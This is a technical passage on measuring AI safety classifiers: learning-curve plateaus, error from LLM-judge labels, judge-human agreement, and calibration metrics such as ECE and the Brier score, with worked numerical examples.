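Sandoval and Topcu report such curves from 100 simulated episodes in which a new category of harm entered the traffic. In each episode, they refitted their classifier with newly labelled texts. In 13 episodes it never returned to within five percentage points of its earlier performance, even with every available label, up to 3,720. Between the first 300 labels and the last, the share of unsafe texts it caught changed by a median of 0.0 points, although it was still rising in two episodes. They measured performance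 against GPT-5-Nano's labels, so these plateaus describe agreement with that judge, and results measured against human labels might differ.

In one of these episodes, about disinformation, a small test set gave a misleading result. The researchers fine-tuned the guard model, which changed its hidden states, and refitted the classifier on them. The classifier then caught 79.1% of the unsafe texts, barely more than the 78.6% it caught with the original guard model. But on a larger test set of 2,820 texts, the classifier passed even with the original guard model. Its earlier failure came from a test set of only 300 texts, on which the measured share of unsafe texts caught had a standard error of 3 to 7 percentage points.

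If the curve really is flat, the operator can train a stronger classifier on the same embeddings, such as boosted decision trees or a small neural network. If it is clearly more accurate, the embedding contained useful information that the weighted sum in logistic regression could not extract. Otherwise, the embedding or the labels are more likely to be the limit. When Sandoval and Topcu tried both alternatives on one data set, logistic regression had the highest ROC-AUC for all three guard models. The operator needs human labels for this comparison, because a stronger classifier may also be better at learning the judge's mistakes.

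The operator can test the embedding by keeping the labels and replacing the embedding model. Testing the labels and the policy requires several people to relabel a sample without seeing the judge's verdict or each other's. The most useful texts to relabel are the ones where the classifier and the judge disagree.

| What the people's labels show | Likely limit | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| They agree with each other and with the judge | the embedding, or too simple a classifier | a better embedding model, shorter pieces of text, a stronger classifier |
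| They agree with each other but not with the judge | label errors | a clearer rubric or a better judge, then new labels |
| They disagree with each other | the policy | a more specific policy, or human review of such cases |

The sample should also include some texts on which the classifier and the judge agree, because a sample of only disagreements would miss any mistakes the classifier has copied from the judge.

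### Measuring accuracy against imperfect labels

Suppose that the judge mislabels 8% of the test texts, and that its errors are independent of the classifier's. A perfect classifier disagrees with the judge on exactly those 8%, so its measured accuracy is 92%. An imperfect classifier can match the judge's label in two ways: both can be right, or both can be wrong. (With only two labels, two wrong answers are the same answer.) If a is the classifier's true accuracy and e is the judge's error rate, then

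measured accuracy = a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

If the judge's labels are 92% accurate and its errors are independent of the classifier's, a classifier that is truly 95% accurate will agree with the labels at a rate of 0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.874 + 0.004 = 0.878. The operator sees 87.8% accuracy and may spend weeks trying to fix errors the classifier didn't make.

An operator who knows the judge's error rate can reverse the calculation:

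a = (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

If the judge mislabels 8% of texts (e = 0.08) and the classifier's errors are independent of the judge's, a measured accuracy of 90% corresponds to a true accuracy of 0.82 / 0.84, or 97.6%. Independent errors would also limit any classifier's agreement with this judge to 92% of texts, so a classifier that agrees on 95% must share some of the judge's errors.

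Label errors distort the measured miss rate much more when unsafe texts are rare. If 20 of 1,000 texts are unsafe and the judge mislabels 1% of them all at random, it labels about 30 texts as unsafe, of which about 10 are safe. A perfect classifier passes those 10, so by the judge's labels it appears to miss a third of the unsafe texts, although its measured accuracy is 99%.

### When the errors are not independent

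A classifier trained on a judge's labels probably shares some of the judge's mistakes. Because their errors may not be independent, the classifier's accuracy could fall anywhere in a wide range, even when we know how accurate the judge is and how often the classifier agrees with it. For example, if the judge is wrong on 8 of 100 texts and the classifier disagrees with the judge on 10, the classifier could be wrong on as few as 2 texts or as many as 18.

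In the worst case, all 10 disagreements fall on texts that the judge labelled correctly. The classifier is wrong on those 10 and also repeats all 8 of the judge's errors, so its true accuracy is 82%. In the best case, 8 of the 10 disagreements fall on the judge's errors. The classifier is right on those 8 and wrong only on the other 2, which makes it 98% accurate. In general,

true accuracy = 1 − j − d + 2x

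where j is the share of texts that the judge gets wrong, d is the share on which the classifier and judge disagree, and x is the share on which they disagree and the classifier is right. Here x can be anything from 0 to 0.08.

The estimate of true accuracy depends heavily on what we assume to be random. If the classifier's errors are independent of the judge's errors, the earlier formula gives 97.6%. If the classifier imitates the judge and disagrees with it at random, the judge is wrong in only 8% of those disagreements. Then x is 0.008 and the true accuracy is 83.6%.

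Human labels on the disagreements are enough to find x. If people side with the classifier in 30% of them, x is 0.03 and the classifier's true accuracy is 88%, which is below the judge's 92%. The classifier is more accurate than the judge exactly when people side with it in more than half of the disagreements. An operator who only wants to know which of the two is better can therefore skip the texts on which they agree. With 200 labelled disagreements, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so a result of 55% would not show which is better.

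### How often judges agree with people

Recent commercial LLMs agree with human labels fairly well. Sandoval and Topcu compared GPT-5-Nano with the human labels in two public data sets of prompts and answers. It agreed on 92.0% of 16,422 items from PKU-SafeRLHF, with a kappa of 0.838, and on 93.0% of 11,708 items from WildGuardMix, with a kappa of 0.766. Kappa is lower on WildGuardMix despite the higher agreement because fewer of its items are unsafe. The published figures imply that fewer than a fifth are, compared with about half in PKU-SafeRLHF.

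A judge can have a good kappa with human annotators and still mislabel many items in the smaller class. If the judge and the annotators disagree equally often in each direction on WildGuardMix, the annotators would label as safe about 19% of the items the judge labeled unsafe.

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) compared the labels of their judge, GPT-5-mini, with those of one human annotator on 500 chatbot answers. Agreement was 90.6% and kappa was 0.81. The judge had labelled 250 of these answers harmful and 250 clean, and this even split raises kappa. In their main experiment, the judge flagged about 7.6% of the answers. If the annotator agreed equally often with the judge's harmful and clean labels, kappa at that share would be about 0.55.

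The highest figure comes from *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.86 with one annotator. That sample also contained extra unsafe answers. Kappa was 0.92 on the 75 English answers, 0.82 on the 55 Chinese ones and 0.81 on the 55 that mixed the two languages. The researchers call this stable. The figures suggest a modest decline outside English, but the samples are too small to be sure.

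They also compared Claude with GPT-4o on 250 answers, few of them unsafe. The two judges agreed on 95.2% of the answers, but kappa was only 0.67. One labelled 21 answers unsafe and the other 19, but they agreed on only 14 of the 26 answers that at least one of them flagged. An operator who switched judges would train the classifier on a substantially different set of unsafe examples.

Small open models can be far worse judges than commercial ones. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) studied chatbots that answer questions using retrieved documents, some of them misleading. Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters judged how dangerous the answers were, and people labelled 194 of the same answers. The table compares the Qwen models' results with those of the commercial judges.

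| Judge | Source | Answers labelled by people | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | *Single Canonical Prompts* | 185, with extra unsafe answers | 0.86 |
| GPT-5-Nano, PKU-SafeRLHF | Sandoval and Topcu | 16,422 | 0.838 |
| GPT-5-mini | Xiao and Aranguri | 500, half flagged by the judge | 0.81 |
| GPT-5-Nano, WildGuardMix | Sandoval and Topcu | 11,708 | 0.766 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | Yu and colleagues | 194 | 0.38 |
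| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Yu and colleagues | 194 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | Yu and colleagues | 194 | 0.12 |

People rated 15% of the answers as dangerous, while the three Qwen judges flagged between 32% and 55%. The judges mostly erred by flagging answers that discussed a risk without encouraging it. Even the 14-billion-parameter judge flagged 24% of the answers that people considered safe. At these rates, nearly two-thirds of its flags were wrong, so most of the examples labeled "unsafe" in a classifier's training data would actually be safe.

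The two smallest judges had a kappa of 0.31 with each other, more than twice the kappa either had with people. They evidently made some of the same mistakes, so agreement between similar judges is weak evidence that their labels are right.

The top and bottom of the table differ in more than model size. Yu and colleagues used a short, general rubric with a scale from 0 to 3, and bad advice based on misleading documents is probably harder to recognise than an answer to an openly harmful request. The three Qwen judges can be compared more fairly because they rated the same answers, and the largest of them did clearly best.

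### How often people agree with each other

Human labels contain errors too, and a judge's agreement with one annotator partly reflects how consistent annotators are. Yu and colleagues had two people rate the same 45 answers. Their kappa was 0.66 on the four-point scale and 0.73 when the ratings were reduced to safe or dangerous. On an expanded set of 450 response pairs, kappa for safety was again 0.66. The annotators agreed with each other far better than any Qwen judge agreed with people, so most of the judges' disagreement with people came from errors in the judges' labels, and only a little from an unclear policy.

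The labellers in Al-Kaswan and colleagues' study of programming requests agreed far more closely, with kappas above 0.9. Their labels described visible features, such as a refusal or a warning, which are probably easier to agree on than how dangerous a piece of advice is. Operators writing a rubric can therefore ask whether the answer contains a working procedure before asking how harmful it is.

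A classifier can match a person's labels more often than two people match each other. Suppose each of two annotators independently matches the consensus on 80% of texts. They agree with each other on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of texts, but a classifier that always predicted the consensus would match either of them on 80%. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) reports a similar gap on MT-Bench, a benchmark on which people choose the better of two chatbot answers. Two people agreed on 64.6% of the choices, while the study's best classifiers matched the human label on 75.6%. By the same calculation, a classifier could reach about 77%.

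### Can a classifier beat its judge?

A classifier can be more accurate than the judge whose labels it was trained on, when both are measured against the true labels. An ideal classifier learns the label the judge gives most often to each kind of text, so it avoids the judge's random errors but repeats the systematic ones. A test that uses the judge's own labels can't show this improvement, because the judge scores 100% on it by definition.

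A classifier trained on a judge's labels can be more accurate than the judge overall and still miss more of one kind of harmful text. Suppose a judge mislabels 800 of 10,000 texts. The texts include 500 harmful answers that open with a polite refusal, and the judge labels 400 of these safe. Its other 400 errors are scattered at random. The classifier avoids the random errors but labels all 500 disguised answers safe. It is 95% accurate, compared with 92% for the judge, but it misses 100 more of the disguised answers. An operator who looked only at accuracy would not notice that the classifier was worse than the judge on the texts an attacker is most likely to exploit.

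Sandoval and Topcu's corrections of guard models provide evidence of both effects. The table compares the verdicts before and after correction. Its last column gives an estimate of how often a system repeated the judge's label on texts where the judge and the human annotators disagreed. The estimate comes from applying the formula above to Sandoval and Topcu's published averages.

| Data set and guard model | Judge's agreement with people | System's agreement with people, before → after | Judge's errors repeated, before → after |
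|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama Guard 3 | 92.0% | 89.2% → 92.2% | 33% → 52% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, WildGuard | 92.0% | 91.7% → 92.3% | 43% → 56% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Beaver | 92.0% | 81.3% → 91.6% | 34% → 52% |
| WildGuardMix, Llama Guard 3 | 93.0% | 95.0% → 94.6% | 31% → 48% |
| WildGuardMix, WildGuard | 93.0% | 98.7% → 95.7% | 11% → 41% |
| WildGuardMix, Beaver | 93.0% | 90.3% → 93.8% | 46% → 46% |

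Even before the correction, the guard models repeated some of the judge's errors, perhaps because those texts were hard or the human label was wrong. After training on the judge's labels, the systems repeated more of these errors in five of the six combinations, which is consistent with copying the judge.

Yet after correction, five of the six systems agreed with people slightly more often than the judge did. Two of these margins are under half a percentage point, too small to mean much, and in two other cases the guard model had already started above the judge. Only Beaver on WildGuardMix clearly moved from below the judge's 93.0% to above it, rising from 90.3% to 93.8%. Unlike an ordinary student model, these systems also kept most verdicts of a guard model trained on other data, which gave them an advantage. The results therefore show that combining two sources with different errors can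 help, but they are weaker evidence about a logistic regression on ordinary embeddings.

### Explaining verdicts better than the teacher

*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) gives a more direct comparison. The researchers trained a small encoder to classify prompts and to mark the words that make a prompt unsafe, using word labels from GPT-4o-mini. One person then marked the unsafe words in 50 prompts from each of three test sets, and the researchers compared the encoder's and GPT-4o-mini's labels with these human labels. The scores are F1, in percent.

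| Model | AEGIS 2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, the teacher | 53.3 | 54.9 | 51.0 |
| Encoder, 86 million parameters | 60.3 | 60.7 | 36.1 |
| Encoder, 304 million parameters | 66.1 | 58.4 | 50.4 |

Both encoders beat their teacher on the first two test sets. On ToxicChat, the larger one nearly matched it, but the smaller one was about 15 points behind. With 50 prompts per set and one annotator, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. The scores also measure how well each model chooses words, so a model could score well while giving the wrong safety verdict.

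The students had better labels than GPT-4o-mini normally produces. The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini twice about every prompt, once why the prompt was safe and once why it was unsafe. They kept its word labels only if both answers matched the data set's existing safety label, even though one of the questions was misleading, and they kept only the words that appeared in both answers. This filter left word labels for 66% to 86% of the prompts, depending on the data set. The result supports filtering a judge's labels against labels from another source, but it doesn't show that a student trained on all of the judge's labels would beat the judge.

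Another of their experiments suggests label quality was a major limit. They trained the same encoder on word labels from three smaller LLMs, counting a word as unsafe only if all three marked it. The 86-million-parameter version's F1 was 10 to 22 points lower than when it was trained on the filtered GPT-4o-mini labels. Since the encoder was the same, the labels must account for most of the gap.

### Information that the verdict leaves out

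Mukherjee and Sitaram asked whether a judge that gives a wrong verdict has the information it needs for the right one. They tested 50 open models on LLMBar, a benchmark in which a judge chooses the better of two answers. In its adversarial part, the worse answer looks better. The judges' verdicts matched the human label only 45.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

The researchers then trained activation probes on the hidden states of the same judges, which reached 84.6%. Much of this came from answer length, since always choosing the shorter answer would score 79.9%. After the researchers removed the influence of length, position and other surface features, the probes still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. The hidden states therefore contained information about answer quality that the verdicts did not reflect.

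These probes were trained on human labels, so they don't show that a classifier can become more accurate than the judge that labeled its training data. A classifier trained on these judges' verdicts would have learned to prefer the worse answer, because the judges were wrong more than half the time on this kind of text. Accuracy rose when the labels changed and the input stayed the same, so the limit had been the verdicts rather than the input.

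Reading the judge's hidden states may improve accuracy only slightly for ordinary moderation. On pairs of answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, the judge's verdicts matched people's 60.8% of the time when averaged over both orders of the answers, and the best probes of its hidden states reached 64.7%. Reading the hidden states gave no advantage on two other tasks, where the judge scored one answer at a time against a rubric, as safety judges usually do.

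### A case of copied errors

Xiao and Aranguri traced harmful behaviour in OLMo 2, an open LLM, to bad labels in its training data. The model was trained on about 378,000 pairs of answers, and GPT-4o's grades decided which answer in each pair was preferred. In some pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the other refused. Before this stage of training, the model complied with almost no harmful requests that ended with a harmless formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. Afterwards, it complied with about 7.6% of them.

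The researchers ranked the pairs by how strongly each one pushed the model towards this behaviour, then retrained it from the earlier checkpoint. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs cut the harmful share to 2.9%, and reversing their labels cut it to 1.7%. The model here is a chatbot instead of a classifier, but the mechanism is the same. Fewer than a tenth of the labels consistently pushed the model towards the wrong behaviour, and the remaining labels did not cancel out their effect.

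### A plateau measured against the judge

Islam and Surdeanu also report a learning curve for their 86-million-parameter encoder. On AEGIS 2.0, its F1 for marking unsafe words was 73.9 when 20% of the training prompts had word labels, 75.2 at 40%, 76.5 at 60% and 76.6 with all the available labels. On WildGuardMix, F1 rose from 71.8 to 73.3. Judging by these curves, an operator would gain little from buying more labels of the same kind.

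These scores appear to be measured against GPT-4o-mini's own word labels. Against the human labels, the same encoder scored only about 60 on both data sets, although on far fewer prompts. Part of that gap comes from disagreements in which neither label is wrong. GPT-4o-mini often marked a single word such as "kill" where the human annotator marked "kill someone", and the researchers attribute most of the disagreements to such differences. More labels would not have closed this part of the gap, but an instruction on how much of a phrase to mark might have.

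## What does expected calibration error measure, and when does it mislead?

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the average gap between a classifier's scores and the share of texts that turn out to be unsafe, which accuracy and ROC-AUC do not measure. Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2015) introduced ECE in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*. One classifier they tested on simulated data separated the two classes almost perfectly, with an ROC-AUC of 1.00 and an accuracy of 99%, but gave poor probabilities, with an ECE of 14%.

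### The reliability diagram

A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every score s,

P(text is unsafe | score = s) = s

Nobody can check calibration exactly on a finite test set, because few texts have the same score. The usual solution is to sort the texts into bins of similar scores and compare each bin's average score with the share of its texts that are unsafe. A reliability diagram plots the average score on the horizontal axis and the share unsafe on the vertical axis. If the classifier is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means the scores in that bin are too high. In Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues' example diagram, events with a predicted probability of 0.5 happen 57% of the time, so that point lies slightly above the diagonal.

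A reliability diagram doesn't show how many texts are in each bin, as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. In moderation, the counts differ enormously because most outputs score near 0, so an operator should plot them alongside the diagram.

### From the diagram to one number

ECE is the average gap between the two numbers, with each bin weighted by its size:

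ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |average score in bin b − share unsafe in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of texts in bin b, N is the number in the whole test set, and Σ means the sum over all bins. The table shows the calculation for 1,000 outputs in three bins.

| Average score | Texts | Unsafe texts | Share unsafe | Gap | Gap × share of all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 800 | 16 | 2% | 3 points | 2.40 points |
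| 0.65 | 150 | 60 | 40% | 25 points | 3.75 points |
| 0.95 | 50 | 30 | 60% | 35 points | 1.75 points |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 7.9%. All three averages are too high, so the ECE also equals the error from estimating the number of unsafe outputs by adding up the scores. The scores add up to 185, but only 106 outputs are unsafe, a difference of 79, or 7.9% of 1,000. If some averages were too high and others too low, the errors in the count would partly cancel, but the ECE would stay large because it ignores the direction of each gap.

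Some papers also report the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 35 points here. Guo and colleagues suggest it for high-risk uses but found it very sensitive to the choice of bins. For one of their image classifiers, it rose from 8% to 82% after they applied a method meant to improve calibration. A bin with only a few items can cause a jump that large.

### Unsafe score or confidence

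The two common versions of ECE can give quite different results for the same classifier. Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues used the probability of the positive class, which in moderation is the unsafe score. Guo and colleagues studied classifiers with many classes, so they compared confidence (the probability of the predicted class) with accuracy. Liu and colleagues apply the confidence version to guard models, as does Hu.

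In the example above, a text with a score of 0.05 gets the verdict "safe" with a confidence of 0.95, and that verdict is right for 784 of 800 texts. A text with a score of 0.95 gets the verdict "unsafe" with the same confidence, but that verdict is right for only 30 of 50. The confidence version puts all 850 texts in one bin, where the average confidence is 95% and the accuracy is 95.8%, so the gap is less than one point. The slight underconfidence of the many "safe" verdicts offsets the large overconfidence of the few "unsafe" ones. The remaining 150 texts still have a gap of 25 points, and the ECE comes to 4.4% instead of 7.9%.

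*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) warns about this kind of cancellation. When a paper reports a lower ECE, it can be hard to tell whether the classifier is better calibrated or more of its errors cancel. The paper suggests computing the error for each class separately, then averaging. With only two classes, computing ECE on the unsafe score serves the same purpose, because the probability of "safe" is one minus that score.

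Liu and colleagues write that an ECE above 10% typically counts as poor calibration. By that standard, both 7.9% and 4.4% are acceptable, even though every score above 0.5 in the example is 25 to 35 points too high. For an operator who acts on those scores, the gap in each bin matters more than the average.

### How bins hide errors

Errors can also cancel inside a single bin of the unsafe score. Suppose that 100 texts score 0.59 and 79 of them are unsafe, while another 100 texts score 0.61 and 41 of them are unsafe. If a bin boundary at 0.60 separates the groups, each has a gap of 20 points between its score and its share of unsafe texts, and the ECE is 20%. If one bin contains both groups, the same classifier has an ECE of zero, because the bin's average score is 0.60 and 60% of its texts are unsafe.

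Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove a general form of this in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*. With unlimited data, putting scores into bins can only lower the measured error or leave it unchanged. For any fixed set of bins, they can also construct a case in which the measured error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. Their construction is artificial, but they found a milder version of the problem on real data. When they measured the calibration of an image classifier with 15 bins, its error was about 2%. With more bins, it was at least twice as high. (They mostly use a version of the error that squares each gap, averages the squares and takes the square root, which gives large gaps more weight.)

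### How small samples exaggerate errors

Adding more bins to remedy this leaves fewer texts in each one, so chance has a larger effect. Suppose that a bin contains 100 texts with a score of 0.5 and that the classifier is perfectly calibrated. The number of unsafe texts has a standard deviation of 5 and is on average about 4 away from 50. The bin therefore shows an average gap of about 4 percentage points despite the perfect calibration. These chance gaps don't cancel between bins, because ECE counts every gap as positive.

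The effect on the overall ECE depends on the number of texts and bins. The table gives the approximate average ECE of a perfectly calibrated classifier whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Texts in the test set | 10 bins | 100 bins |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 3% |
| 100,000 | 0.3% | 1% |

Real scores are rarely this evenly spread, so Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated classifiers with realistic scores in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*. They fitted curves to the outputs of ten image classifiers and drew artificial test sets from those curves, so they knew the true calibration error and could compare the estimates with it. The standard ECE was biased, and it became less trustworthy as calibration improved, with the largest bias for perfectly calibrated classifiers.

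In another simulation, detecting a true calibration error of 2% took more than 10,000 samples. With fewer than 500, only errors above 10% were reliably detectable. Many safety test sets are smaller than this. Hu uses the ECE of all his items together as his main measure because estimates for a single source, with only about 200 items, are biased upwards.

Using too few bins hides real calibration errors and lowers the estimate, while using too many adds false errors and raises it. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with the size of the test set, but it also depends on the true calibration curve, which the operator is trying to find out. Two published ECE values are therefore comparable only if they use the same test set, the same number and kind of bins, and the same version of the formula. Most papers use 10 or 15 bins.

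### Equal-width and equal-mass bins

Equal-width bins divide the range of scores into equal intervals, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. They are the usual choice but work poorly for moderation. If 97% of outputs score below 0.1, the first of ten bins holds all of those outputs and the other nine split the remaining 3%. In the confidence version, confidence is never below 0.5 when there are two classes, so only five of ten bins between 0 and 1 are useful.

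Equal-mass bins each contain the same number of texts. Roelofs and colleagues found that these bins gave less biased results than equal-width bins with every binned estimator they tested, though the advantage was smaller when the scores were less skewed. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, a study of a screening tool for tissue images, uses equal-mass bins because equal-width bins leave the high-score range empty when one class is rare. But when Hu computed ECE with both kinds of bins for six general-purpose models, the models ranked in the same order.

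Equal-mass bins can hide miscalibration among the scores that matter most to a moderator. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 outputs score 0.9 and half of those are unsafe, while the rest score 0.01 and 1% of them are unsafe. With 15 equal-mass bins, each bin holds about 667 outputs, so the top bin mixes the 100 high scores with 567 low ones. The average score in that bin is 0.14 and 8% of its outputs are unsafe, so the reliability diagram shows a gap of 6 points, although the gap for the high scores alone is 40 points. The ECE is the same as it would be if the high scores had their own bin, but the diagram no longer shows which scores cause the error.

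### Corrected and smooth versions

One way to reduce the upward bias is to estimate it and subtract it. The debiased estimator, which Kumar and colleagues took from weather forecasting, works with squared gaps. From each bin's squared gap it subtracts

share unsafe × (1 − share unsafe) / (n_b − 1)

which is about how large the squared gap would be from chance alone. For example, suppose that 54 of 100 texts with a score of 0.5 are unsafe. The squared gap is 0.04², or 0.0016. The correction is 0.54 × 0.46 / 99, or 0.0025, and the result is −0.0009. A negative value looks odd, but it simply means that the gap is smaller than chance would normally produce. Over many such bins the positive and negative values cancel, and the total for a calibrated classifier comes out near zero. Kumar and colleagues prove that the ordinary estimate needs a number of samples proportional to the number of bins,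 while the debiased one needs a number proportional only to its square root.

They suggest a rougher correction for the ordinary ECE, which uses absolute gaps. They simulate how much the share of unsafe examples in each bin would vary by chance, measure how much this variation increases the average gap, and subtract the increase. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) replaces the simulation with a faster, direct calculation.

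Roelofs and colleagues developed another estimator that chooses the number of bins from the data. It starts with two equal-mass bins and adds more as long as the share of positive items never falls from one bin to the next. A sensible classifier's higher scores should mean a higher risk, so a fall is probably noise and a sign that the bins have become too small. In the realistic simulations, this estimator's average bias was about a third lower than the debiased estimator's, but the debiased estimator did better when the classifier was perfectly calibrated.

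The choice of estimator can affect practical decisions. In one study, researchers used estimates of calibration error to choose the best of three methods for correcting each of ten image classifiers' probabilities. Using the standard ECE led to the same choice as using their best reconstruction of the true error for three classifiers, while using their own estimator did so for seven.

Other versions avoid bins. Smooth ECE, developed by Błasiok and Nakkiran, starts with each text's residual, which is its label (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe) minus its score. At each score, it averages the residuals of nearby texts, giving the closest texts the most weight. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains that the method adjusts the weights near 0 and 1 to avoid distortion at the edges, and automatically chooses the width of the neighbourhood by searching for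 the width that equals the resulting error. The edge adjustment is useful in moderation because most scores lie near 0.

*How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) adds random noise to the classifier's logits instead. It proves that the resulting estimate approaches its true value as the test set grows, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as 1/√(nσ), where n is the number of texts and σ is the amount of noise. Someone still has to choose σ, which the paper compares to choosing the width of a neighbourhood.

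Smoothing does not always change a reliability diagram much. *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026), a statistics paper, drew its diagram with bins and with smoothing, and the two mostly agreed. An operator with plenty of data can probably use simple bins, as long as they are narrow enough where the scores matter.

Another bin-free check shows the direction of the errors. The oral cancer study fits a logistic regression that predicts the true label from the logit of the score, ln(p / (1 − p)). The slope is 1 if the scores are calibrated and below 1 if they are too extreme. A second fit keeps the slope at 1 and estimates only the intercept, which should be 0 and is negative if the scores are too high overall. For the 1,000 outputs in the first table, the slope is about 0.80 and the intercept about −1.25. The classifier is therefore overconfident and also overestimates the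 probability of harm overall, which an ECE of 7.9% doesn't show.

### Intervals and a test against chance

An ECE from a test set is an estimate, and a bootstrap interval shows how much it could vary. The software draws texts at random from the test set to make a new set of the same size, in which some texts appear several times and others not at all, and computes the ECE again. It repeats this a thousand times or more and reports the range that contains, say, the middle 95% of the results. Hu used 2,000 repetitions and got an interval of 10.5% to 15.3% for a model with an ECE of 12.7%. If the test set contains several answers to the same prompt, the software should draw whole prompts with all their answers, because answers to the same prompt are not independent.

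A bootstrap interval does not correct the upward bias. Nearly every resampled set has an ECE above zero, so even a perfectly calibrated classifier's interval would usually exclude zero. To test whether an ECE is larger than chance would produce, the operator can assume the scores are correct, draw an artificial label for each text that is "unsafe" with a probability equal to its score, and compute the ECE against these labels. Repeating this many times shows which values a perfectly calibrated classifier with the same scores would produce. For the 1,000 outputs in the example, that classifier's ECE would average about 1.1%, so the observed 7.9% clearly reflects real miscalibration.

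### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the classifier's score and the label. For a score of 0.9, the squared difference is 0.01 if the text is unsafe and 0.81 if it is safe. The Brier score needs no bins, and on average a classifier gets its best result by giving the true probability. *Achieving well-informed decision-making in drug discovery* notes that calibration errors such as ECE lack this last property. They ignore how well the scores separate the classes, so a classifier can get a perfect result with scores that contain almost no information.

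The Brier score does take separation into account, and it splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

The table shows the parts for the 1,000 outputs in the example, which have a base rate of 10.6%.

| Part | How to work it out | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | average squared gap between score and share unsafe | 0.0162 |
| Resolution | average squared difference between each bin's share unsafe and the base rate | 0.0311 |
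| Uncertainty | base rate × (1 − base rate) | 0.0948 |
| Brier score | 0.0162 − 0.0311 + 0.0948 | 0.0799 |

Reliability is the squared counterpart of ECE, and lower is better. Resolution is higher when the true shares differ more between bins, so it measures how well a classifier separates risky texts from harmless ones. Uncertainty depends only on the test set. If the operator replaced the three scores with the true shares of 0.02, 0.40 and 0.60, reliability would fall to zero and the Brier score to 0.0637. No further change to those scores could improve the Brier score, so the operator would need a classifier that separates the texts better. The split is exact if all texts in a bin have the same score and approximate otherwise.

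*Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) recommends plotting calibration together with sharpness, a measure of how much information the scores carry. The researchers found that diagrams showing only calibration made it much harder to compare two ways of correcting a classifier's probabilities.

Brier scores from different test sets are not comparable. The score's uncertainty part is 0.25 on a set that is half unsafe, but about 0.001 on traffic with one unsafe output in 1,000. A classifier that learned only this base rate, and predicted it for every output, would get a Brier score of about 0.001 there, which looks excellent next to a good classifier's score on a balanced set.

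### A perfect ECE with nothing found

Kumar and colleagues give the example of a classifier that sees equal numbers of cats and dogs and always answers 0.5. It is perfectly calibrated but useless. The problem is worse in moderation because unsafe outputs are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 outputs are unsafe. A program that gives every output a score of 0.001 has an ECE of zero and finds none of them.

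The table compares this constant score with two classifiers that each catch 8 of the 10 unsafe outputs at a threshold of 0.4. The calibrated classifier gives 16 outputs a score of 0.5, and 8 of those are unsafe. The overconfident classifier gives 50 outputs a score of 0.9, and again 8 are unsafe. Both give all remaining outputs a score of 0.0002.

| | Constant score | Calibrated classifier | Overconfident classifier |
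|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0% | about 0% | 0.37% |
| Brier score | 0.0010 | 0.0006 | 0.0036 |
| Unsafe outputs caught | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Outputs flagged | 0 | 16 | 50 |
| Average score of flagged outputs | none | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Precision | undefined | 50% | 16% |

The constant score and the calibrated classifier have the same ECE. The Brier score separates them, but it ranks the overconfident classifier below the constant score. That ranking fairly reflects the quality of the probabilities, but it is a bad guide to which program to use, because the overconfident classifier flags 50 outputs, eight of them unsafe, and the constant score finds no unsafe outputs. An operator therefore needs the miss rate and false-alarm rate as well as any measure of calibration. In Hu's main ranking of five general-purpose models, the model with the lowest ECE also missed more harmful items than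 any other.

The overconfident classifier's ECE of 0.37% is also misleading. Its scores for flagged outputs are 74 points too high, but those outputs are only 0.5% of the total. The other 9,950 outputs look harmless and are easy to calibrate on, so they keep the average low.

### Measuring the gap where it matters

The simplest remedy is to measure the gap only among flagged texts, by subtracting the precision from their average score. For the overconfident classifier, the gap is 0.90 − 0.16 = 0.74. In the example with 1,000 outputs and a threshold of 0.5, the 200 flagged texts have an average score of 0.725 and the precision is 0.45, so the gap is 0.275.

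This measurement needs few labels if the gap is large. If people label 50 flagged outputs and find 8 unsafe, the true precision is probably between about 8% and 29%. That range is wide, but it rules out 90%. If the flagged texts cover a wide range of scores, the operator should split them into two or three bins so that errors in opposite directions don't cancel.

Hu uses another remedy, class-conditional ECE, which computes the confidence version of ECE separately for truly harmful and truly benign texts. One model had an ECE of 3% on harmful items and 73% on benign ones, because it confidently flagged most of the benign items. Class-conditional ECE also reveals the failure of the constant score of 0.001, which wrongly labels all 10 unsafe outputs "safe" with 99.9% confidence. Its ECE is 99.9% on unsafe outputs and 0.1% on safe ones.

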